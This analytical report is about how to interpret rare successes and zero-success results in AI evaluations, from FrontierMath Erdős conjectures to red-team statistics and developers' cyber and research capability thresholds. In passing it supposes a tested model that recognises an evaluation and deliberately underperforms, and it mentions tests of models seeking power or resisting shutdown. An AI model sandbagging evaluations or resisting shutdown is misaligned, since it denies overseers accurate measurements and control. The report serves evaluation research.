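The extra successes were expensive. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures, compared with $10,000 each in the benchmark run.

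The 172 failures are too few to show that the other conjectures were beyond the model. They amount to about three attempts per conjecture, and a conjecture with a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts 73% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, 12 more than GPT-6 Astra had resolved in these tests. Many of the solutions came from a large set of results that OpenAI released that month.

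Successes on the same problem can also differ in value. Problem 126 is about how many primes divide the sums of pairs taken from n different whole numbers. Erdős wanted a proof that this number grows faster than the logarithm of n. GPT-6 Astra's proofs used three distinct arguments, which showed that this number grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). The last result is much stronger than the others, but the benchmark gives all three the same mark.

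### The gap on ordinary benchmarks

The problems in the original FrontierMath benchmark have known answers, and those in its hardest section, Tier 4, are research-level. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
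|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 2 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0 of 68 |

If one model has two successes and another has none, the ratio between their success counts is not meaningful. The counts alone are also weak evidence that the models differ, because if they were equally good, a particular one would get both successes a quarter of the time.

The repeated attempts provide much stronger evidence. After its first success on each of problems 74 and 126, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eight further attempts. The other four models made eight attempts at the same two problems and failed every time. If all the models had been equally good at these problems, the chance of this split would have been less than one in 10,000. Each of GPT-6 Astra's successes on them cost under $300, so its larger budgets don't explain the difference.

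The Tier 4 scores are compatible with this result. The odds of success at 98% are about 16 times those at 75%. If the odds on a typical Erdős conjecture differed by the same factor, a 3% success rate for GPT-6 Astra would correspond to about 0.2% for GPT-5.5, which would then most likely resolve none of the 68. The factor of 16 is very rough, because Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems and a score of 98% means about one failure. The tests also require different skills, since Tier 4 problems require an answer rather than a proof in Lean.

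### The supposed ceiling on FrontierMath

In October 2025, before AI was solving well-known open problems, Epoch AI tested how many more problems the models of the time could solve with repeated attempts. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers. The table shows pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

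| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never reach 50%. As a check, it gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

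That result rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more attempts, but it doesn't rule out very rare successes. If each of the ten problems had a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, there would still be a 37% chance that all 1,000 attempts failed. Epoch AI made a similar point with the example of a ten-step problem. If a model gets each step right half the time, it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

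Trying different models and tools solved more additional problems than repeating runs of the same model did. Together, the models that Epoch AI had tested had solved 57% of the problems at least once. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Epoch AI estimated that further runs of all these models might raise the share solved to at most 70%.

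The ceiling applied only to the models of October 2025, and scores rose quickly with later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the same three tiers in a single run, more than GPT-5 had solved across 32 runs. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in one run, while the standard GPT-5.4 needed ten runs to solve the same share at least once. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the three easier tiers, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

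But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the original problems. A corrected version in June fixed errors in 42% of the problems. The models' ranking stayed similar, but all their scores rose, so Fable 5's 87% is not directly comparable with the earlier 50%.

The errors also weaken the estimate of the ceiling. When Epoch AI made the estimate, it knew of errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10%. If 42% of the 290 problems were faulty, that would be about 122, close to the 125 that no model had solved. These may not be mostly the same problems, and models may have solved some of the faulty ones. But if the answer key is wrong, a model can give the right answer 132 times and be marked wrong every time. Faulty problems therefore probably explain some of the apparent limit on GPT-5.

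### Hundreds of results from 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by an AI model, containing 372 results in many fields of mathematics. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore produced a result for about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%.

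Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that all the Lean statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, including the failures.

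These rates are hard to compare with earlier ones, because the problems were different:

| Search | Problems | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra, September | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372, including about 234 full solutions | 9%, or 6% for full solutions |

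The rate barely changed between May and September, but progress had not necessarily stalled. Epoch AI's test used only problems that Bloom considered among the hardest and most interesting, while many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure. When evaluators move to harder problems as models improve, the success rate can stay low even if the models have become much more capable.

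### Better models, more attempts and human help

By December 2026, AI was helping to solve many of the best-known problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models.

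The ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI companies chose to announce. An earlier review, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), also avoided this dependence by using older lists of open problems. It found only three that people had solved with AI that year.

But djbinder's count covers problems rather than attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each of the 100 problems per attempt, it would solve about a third of them with 40 independent attempts at each. A much better model could solve as many with one attempt at each.

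FrontierMath Erdős is the clearest evidence that better models matter, because every model was given the same problems without human help and only GPT-6 Astra succeeded. OpenAI's October release also suggests that many solutions no longer require a huge search. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the released solutions came from one prompt to one agent.

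Earlier models might have produced some of these results if anyone had tried them on the right problem. One of OpenAI's ten August results showed that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a long-standing question in algebra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that two publicly available models, Sol and Fable, later proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. But the people using them had the advantage of knowing that the problem could be solved and that such groups exist.

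A large search can also help with a single problem. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That equals about 100 years of work by one agent, and TechSpot reports that the computing cost millions of dollars. The October results came from the same internal model, mostly with far less compute. Measuring how much the number of agents mattered would require repeated attempts at the Navier–Stokes problem with the same model and fewer agents.

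Human help is the hardest cause to measure. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Price also gave each proposed solution to a fresh chat to check, and repeated this until the proof seemed to work. They supplied little of the mathematics, but their methods may have raised the success rate considerably.

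Experts can contribute much more. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, which covers a separate collection of unsolved problems, describes a solution that the organization declined to credit to AI. One of the people who found it had said that separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the model received on the others.

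## What zero or few successes can show

Epoch AI tested five models on 68 open conjectures, and four of the models resolved none. Zero successes put an upper limit on a model's success probability, but that limit can be surprisingly high.

### The limit for a clean sheet

If a model's success probability is p, its chance of failing n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, an evaluator rules out any value of p that would produce a clean sheet less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit:

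(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds in about a quarter of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company attack. The upper limit on its success rate was therefore 26%, not far below the 30% achieved by Mythos Preview's first checkpoint.

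The same problem arises in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons at a time when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations can only say that the risk of death is probably below 10%.

When the tasks differ, the limit applies to their average success probability. GPT-5.6 Sol's 68 failures on the Erdős conjectures give a limit of 4.3%, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score of 2.9%. For any one conjecture that a model tried once and failed, the limit is 95%.

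A single success doesn't make the estimate much more precise. One success in 100 attempts is compatible with rates from about 0.05% to 4.7%, if the evaluator allows a 5% chance of error at each end. The upper limit is only slightly higher than the 3.0% for zero successes in 100 attempts. The main change is at the lower end, because a genuine success rules out a probability of zero.

### Telling 0.1% from 1%

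Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds at a task 0.1% or 1% of the time. If the rate is 1%, the model has only a 5% chance of failing all 299 of 299 attempts, so the evaluator could take any success as a sign of the higher rate. But if the rate is 0.1%, the model still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator can make this error less likely by requiring more successes, but would then need more attempts to keep the chance of missing the higher rate at 5%.

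| Attempts | Successes required to conclude 1% | Chance of missing a 1% model | Chance of wrongly flagging a 0.1% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 3 | 5% | 3% |

About 630 attempts are enough to keep both errors at or below 5%, if the evaluator knows the rate is one of these two values.

Comparing two models with unknown rates takes more attempts. If their true rates are 0.1% and 1%, the evaluator needs roughly 900 attempts with each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically clear difference. At $10 per attempt, about the average for AISI's hacking tasks, testing both models on one task would cost $18,000. At $300 per attempt, the limit in FrontierMath Erdős, it would cost $540,000.

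Smaller differences take more attempts to detect. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with the same 80% chance takes about 3,700 attempts per model.

### How far a clean sheet can move belief

An upper limit doesn't tell an evaluator how likely it is that the model is safe. That also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. Kaur therefore asks how much a test result should change the odds between a higher and a lower rate of harmful outputs:

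odds after = odds before × (chance of the result at the higher rate / chance of the result at the lower rate)

Suppose an evaluator thinks that rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, then tests the model on 520 prompts and gets no harmful outputs. This result has a 0.54% chance of occurring at the higher rate and a 7.4% chance at the lower one. The lower rate is now 13.7 times as likely as the higher one, so the evaluator should be about 93% confident that the lower rate is correct.

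Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change these odds, given the testing budget. Zero successes would be the strongest possible evidence for the lower rate, so the ceiling in this example is 13.7. Rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise it.

The table converts Kaur's figures for 520 independent prompts into factors. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, is the same size. In each row, the lower rate is half the higher one.

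| Rates compared | Effect of a clean sheet | Effect of one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.95 times towards the higher rate |
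| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 times towards the lower rate | 1.99 times towards the higher rate |

As successes become rarer, seeing none in a test is less help to an evaluator choosing between two possible success rates, because that result is likely at both. With 520 prompts, the chance of seeing no successes is 95% if the rate is 0.01% and 97% if it is 0.005%.

When the rates being compared are ten times lower, an evaluator needs about ten times as many prompts to tell them apart. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes zero successes on 458 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that such tests can be useful for common harms but that developers need other kinds of evidence for very rare ones.

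### When one success outweighs a clean sheet

With 520 prompts, finding no harmful outputs and finding exactly one change the odds by equal factors when the higher rate is about 0.13%. One harmful output is stronger evidence than none if the higher rate is below that, and weaker if it is above.

A single success is still informative when the rates being compared are high. If the higher rate is above about 0.27%, one harmful output in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because evaluators would expect more than one at the higher rate. At 1%, for example, they would expect about five. Zero harmful outputs would be even stronger evidence for the lower rate.

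In Kaur's table, the higher rate is only twice the lower one, so one harmful output can at most double the odds of the higher rate. When the two rates being compared are 0.1% and 1%, each success multiplies the odds of the higher rate by ten and each failure multiplies them by about 0.991, so one success cancels out about 254 failures.

A success matters more if the question is whether the model can do something at all. Kaur points out that when success is rare, zero successes are almost no evidence that a model is incapable, since a capable model would probably score zero too. A reproduced success can be strong evidence. If an incapable model would appear to succeed on the test only 1% of the time, an apparent success can raise the odds that the model is capable by a factor of up to 100. The factor is lower if a capable model would also often fail the test.

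### Attempts that count for less

These calculations assume independent attempts. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will often refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for the effective number of attempts:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth only about 153. The upper limit for a clean sheet then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that putting the effective number into the exact formula gives only an approximation.

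Evaluators also need to be clear about what they are counting. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Kaur notes that readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

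When an expert tries a hundred versions of an attack, adapting each one to the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the attempts aren't independent. That one trial can still provide more evidence than a large set of fixed prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable by nine. With fixed prompts that produce harm 0.1% of the time in unsafe models and 0.05% in acceptable ones, the same shift would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses.

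If the campaign succeeded against both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure would provide no evidence either way. Kaur therefore recommends measuring how often a test succeeds on a reference model known to have the ability. This check can still mislead if the model being tested recognises the evaluation and deliberately does badly.

A result of zero successes also applies only to the compute budget the evaluator allowed. AISI found that raising the budget can change which tasks a model can complete.

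### Testing a task in stages

When complete successes are too rare to count, an evaluator can look for successes at parts of the task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method, which splits a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator tests each stage separately, starting the agent in a state where the earlier stages are already complete. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product of the results:

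P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a task has three stages and the agent has a 10% chance of passing each, so its chance of completing the task is 0.1%. In 100 attempts at the whole task, it has about a 90% chance of having no successes. In 100 attempts at each stage, it will pass each about ten times, which is enough to estimate the overall rate to within a factor of about three. Estimating the rate that precisely from whole-task attempts would take about 3,400 attempts.

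In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that involved running commands, writing Python code and solving logic and mathematics problems. They chose tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, which should suit the method. Most of the tests used GPT-4o. For each task, they ran 100 attempts at the whole task and 100 at each stage, then compared the method's estimate with the success rate measured directly.

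The researchers first counted an attempt as a success only if the agent answered every stage correctly and in order. The measured success rate then fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

The estimates were too low because agents could reach the right answer without following the planned stages. A programmer can often fix several bugs in any order, for example, but the milestone method counts only one route. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for complex real-world tasks, which usually have more possible routes.

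An underestimate is the more dangerous error here because it could lead a developer to release a model with safeguards that are too weak. The stage results are still useful for finding where an agent gets stuck. But before reporting the product of the stage success rates as the chance of completing the task, an evaluator should check that the agent can't complete it another way.

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating the probability of success on stages that the agent never completes. At each step, the model produces a set of possible actions, and software ranks them by how likely the model was to choose them. A human expert picks the first one that seems useful. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimate by 1 / (i(i + 1)).

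This formula gives a factor of one half even when the expert always picks the model's first choice. An agent that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%, although it might complete the task every time. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little relation to the measured rates and were always too low.

### How much progress a failure erases

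Even an accurate estimate of the chance of success in one attempt doesn't tell us what an attacker could achieve with many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends heavily on whether the agent loses its earlier progress when it fails.

Their example uses Phuong and colleagues' published results on a four-stage task. Two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every stage, giving 40 failures per model. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many step attempts, meaning attempts at a single stage, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They require 97.5% confidence in the answer.

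The 40 failures limit how high the success rates at the four stages could plausibly be. If the rates are equal, the highest plausible rate p solves (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, which gives p = 8.8%.

Suppose that every failure sends the agent back to the start. It then needs four successes in a row. In B step attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a run could begin, so

chance of completing the task ≤ (B − 3) × p⁴

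This stays below 1% for up to 169 step attempts. A more precise computer-assisted calculation, which also covers unequal success rates, raises that limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs any four successes, however many failures come between them. At 8.8% per stage, its chance of completing the task is 0.8% after ten step attempts and 1.2% after 11. The same result of zero successes therefore supports the 1% limit only for at most ten step attempts. After 185 step attempts, an agent with these success rates would almost certainly have finished.

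Extra testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. The table shows the largest number of step attempts for which the 1% limit holds, using the simpler formula for an agent that restarts.

| Failures recorded at each stage | Agent restarts after each failure | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each stage. The chance of four successes in a row falls to about a sixteenth of its previous value. An agent that restarts can therefore make far more attempts before reaching the limit, while one that keeps its progress can make only about twice as many.

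Many real tasks fall between these extremes. An intruder who has stolen a password can usually use it again after a later step fails, but may have to start over if the defenders notice and reset every account. The model used by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divides a task into segments, so that a failure erases progress in the current segment but not in completed ones. Evaluators who report only the number of failures at each stage omit how much progress a failure erases, which can change the number of safe attempts from 185 to ten.

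### The untested assumption

Both figures depend on the assumption that an agent in real use never has a better chance of succeeding at a stage than it had in the evaluation, whatever happened earlier in the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. The evaluation doesn't test it, and it can fail if the prepared starting states differ from those the agent reaches by itself, or if the agent learns from its failures.

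It can also fail if success at different stages has a common cause. Suppose an agent thinks of the right technique in 1% of campaigns, and the technique lets it complete every stage. In separate tests, it would succeed at each stage 1% of the time. Multiplying the rates for a two-stage task gives 0.01%, but the agent would complete the task in 1% of campaigns, a hundred times as often.

The calculation also excludes other routes to the goal, which were the main source of error in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. The figures of 185 and ten step attempts therefore show how much the result depends on retained progress, but they are not established safe limits for the Gemini models.

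### Forecasting from the largest measured probabilities

Some failures may come much closer to success than others, but a count of zero successes doesn't show the difference. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict behaviour that never appeared in testing. A developer may test a model on a few hundred or thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions.

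For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model produces an unwanted output. If that output is one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word or part of a word. Otherwise, they have to sample many responses to the query and count how many show the unwanted behaviour.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A larger set of queries is likely to include some with even higher ones. To predict how high, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

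ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a and b are constants estimated from the ten scores. For example, extending the line from a test of only 1,000 queries gives the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed. The approach comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, one of which corresponds to the straight line.

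The line implies that −ln p for the most dangerous query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two.

| How unusual the query is | Probability of the unwanted output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| One in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| One in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

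A test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no successes. However, the forecast is that 100,000 queries would probably include at least one with around a 10% chance of success.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous technical information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their versions before safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when about 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000.

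The forecasts by Jones and colleagues had an average error of 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are therefore more useful as a warning that a behaviour may appear than as an estimate of exactly how often it will.

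In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete responses instead of calculating the probability of one particular sentence. They forecast whether any of a larger set of queries would produce a harmful answer more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, but the answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

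The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues suggest extending the line to millions or billions of queries, but they could not check such forecasts because of the cost. Their method, like those for predicting pass@k from a small number of attempts, depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data. They also fit the line to only ten points, so a different sample of queries can give a noticeably different forecast.

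The method also requires the test queries to be a representative sample of those the model will receive after release. A developer could draw them from past use or a small trial, but attackers may invent new approaches once they see how the model responds. The forecast could then be far too low, even if the line fits the test data perfectly.

Kaur gives some evidence that public safety tests do not represent ordinary use. By two measures, the prompts in two such tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. This is less worrying if the tests are meant to imitate attackers, but Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

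Applying the method to long agentic tasks would take a lot of compute. An agent can complete a cyberattack through many sequences of actions, so an evaluator can't calculate the agent's chance of success from a single output. The evaluator would have to run many full attempts on each target to measure that chance, and might still see no successes on most targets.

### Failures that nobody has named

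All these methods require the evaluator to decide in advance what to count. Before release, a developer may also want to know how likely the model is to fail in a way that testing has not revealed. In the 1950s, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate a similar quantity, the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 test sessions include 20 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 2%.

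*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to help developers decide when to stop testing. A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% limit after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The new method gives a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a version of Good's method adjusted for repeated checking.

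The developer still needs a reliable way to recognise failures and to decide whether two are of the same kind. The basic method also requires test sessions that are representative of real use, although an extension allows for known differences. The limit covers how often new kinds of failure will occur, but not how much damage they could do.

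## Which measurements dangerous-capability thresholds should rest on

Most dangerous-capability thresholds describe an ability in words, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, but few specify how many attempts the model may make, how often it must succeed or how much a success may cost. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether a model that writes a working exploit in 1% of its attempts has crossed the threshold.

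### How developers set thresholds now

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses three alternatives to capability thresholds. A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is easy to measure, but the threshold can miss small, dangerous models. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers lack the accident records to make such estimates reliably. With an outcome threshold, the developer names a harmful event and tests whether the model could make it possible. Capability thresholds are the most common, because they are a better guide to danger than compute and easier to apply than estimates of risk.

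The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its members' thresholds for cyberattacks as of January 2026. The table paraphrases six of them.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Wording that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | "reasonably hardened" |
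| OpenAI, Critical | Write exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal | "many" |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "sufficient" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best security practice | "best-practice" |
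| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | "reliable" |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | "material" |

None of these thresholds is a score or specifies a number of attempts or a budget, but their wording still affects whether rare successes count. Meta's "reliable exploitation" could mean that the model nearly always produces an exploit, or that the exploits it does produce nearly always work. A model that writes one dependable exploit in a hundred attempts would meet only the second reading. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so a rare success could count if enough people were likely to try.

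The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant". It recommends basing decisions on several evaluations, since one is unlikely to be conclusive, but adds that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and one concerns automated research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on written arguments.

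Parts of the policy are nevertheless quite exact. A model crosses the higher weapons threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates can use it in place of a kind of expert of whom there are only a few hundred in the world. The research threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before, and automation is a plausible cause.

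Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 without treating it as crossing the research threshold. The next day, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Outside opinion was mixed. METR (2026), summarizing its tests of Mythos 5.2, judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the system card's decision not to apply the threshold, citing a separate METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three. If that estimate measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, it is too close to the twofold mark,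 and too uncertain, to settle whether the threshold was met.

Acting on a forecast gives a developer time to prepare for a danger, but outsiders can't check a forecast against current test results. Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to check by publishing the rate of progress it expects by a given date.

OpenAI's highest ratings have been for cyberattacks. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel during expert-led tests, and built working exploits. This is evidence about the worst outcome the model can produce rather than its average score. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists the next model as Critical for cyberattacks, High for biology and chemistry, and High for self-improvement. OpenAI's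 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations behind different levels, such as High and Critical biological capabilities, so readers can at least see which tests bear on which decision.

Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Some revision is reasonable as knowledge improves, but it makes successive decisions hard to compare. For a while after a change, a developer could report whether each model crosses the old threshold as well as the new one.

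GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks like these as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must define measurable tiers of risk and allow a safety margin for mistakes in testing, but they choose the tests and the numbers themselves.

### The argument for counting rare successes

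The case for basing thresholds on rare successes has four premises:

1. Harm depends on how many successes attackers get, not on a model's average score.
2. Attackers can try again after a failure.
3. Attackers can tell when an attempt has worked.
4. The test resembles the conditions that attackers would face.

If all four premises are true, a model with a low success rate at a very harmful task may need strong safeguards, even if its average score is modest. Whether each premise is true depends on the threat.

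Some harms depend on a model's average success rate. Another of Meta's thresholds concerns widespread economic damage from long-running scams. If a scammer's AI model deceives 1% of the million people it contacts, it has 10,000 victims. Each further percentage point adds another 10,000, so one extra success hardly matters. Automated research also depends partly on the average, because a company can't replace its staff with a model that finishes one project in a hundred.

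But these are averages for the harmful activity itself, and we can still infer little about them from a benchmark average over hundreds of mixed tasks. Research can also depend on rare successes, since one good idea may speed up everyone's work.

Someone writing exploits offline can retry easily, but retrying is risky for an intruder on a guarded network. Each attempt to make a biological weapon requires obtaining materials and spending time in a laboratory, and may attract attention.

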